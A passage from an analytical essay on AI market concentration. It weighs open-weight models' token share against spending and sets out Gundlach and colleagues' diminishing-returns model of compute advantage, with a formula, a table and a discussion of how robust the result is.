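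Open-weight models are cheaper, so their share of tokens can overstate how far customers have moved away from the leading developers. If, for illustration, their tokens cost a fifth as much as those of closed models, a 35% share of tokens would be only about 10% of spending. Many businesses also run open-weight models on chips owned by the same hyperscalers, so wider use of these models need not make chip ownership less concentrated.

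#### Diminishing returns to compute

A more fundamental objection is that extra compute may bring a smaller and smaller advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose training budget grows every year with one that always spends $1,000. They assume that prediction error falls with compute C as:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective. The richer developer also increases its budget 3.57-fold. Its lead grows at first, but both models approach the same minimum error of 1.7, so the gap eventually closes. The gap peaks after:

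t = ln(ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) / ln(1.4 × 2.8)) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The result depends on both developers having the same algorithms. The last column below applies the formula to a case where the poorer developer benefits only from cheaper hardware:

| Years | Ratio of budgets | Gap in error, shared algorithms | Gap in error, secret algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
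| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

When developers share algorithms, the advantage from a budget 340,000 times as large falls to less than half its peak after ten years. The gap is more than five times as large, and shrinks only slowly, when they keep algorithms secret. Leading developers are becoming more secretive, which weakens the argument, although open-weight developers have kept up better than expected from the last column.

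The exponent also matters, because using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155 moves the peak from about three years to about nine. Gundlach and colleagues consider their conclusion robust to such changes, but six more years is a long time for anyone worried about what a leading company might do in the meantime.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared models by price. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. This is good evidence that cheap models improve, but weaker evidence against concentration. Leading developers sell cheap models too, so users can get better AI without any new company controlling it. Scores also have to converge near the top of a benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the data were inconclusive,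 and the gap seemed constant or even growing.

The theory applies best to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let developers use compute to generate new training data. Leading developers have greatly increased their spending on both since 2024. A small lead can also be decisive in direct competition, for example when an attacker and a defender search for the same software flaw.

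Scarce computing capacity could make both sides partly right. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best. Any given level of capability would then keep spreading, even as fewer organisations could afford the newest models. A tracker would need to measure these trends separately, using the lag of cheap and open-weight models behind the frontier to measure the spread of capability, and shares of compute to measure concentration.
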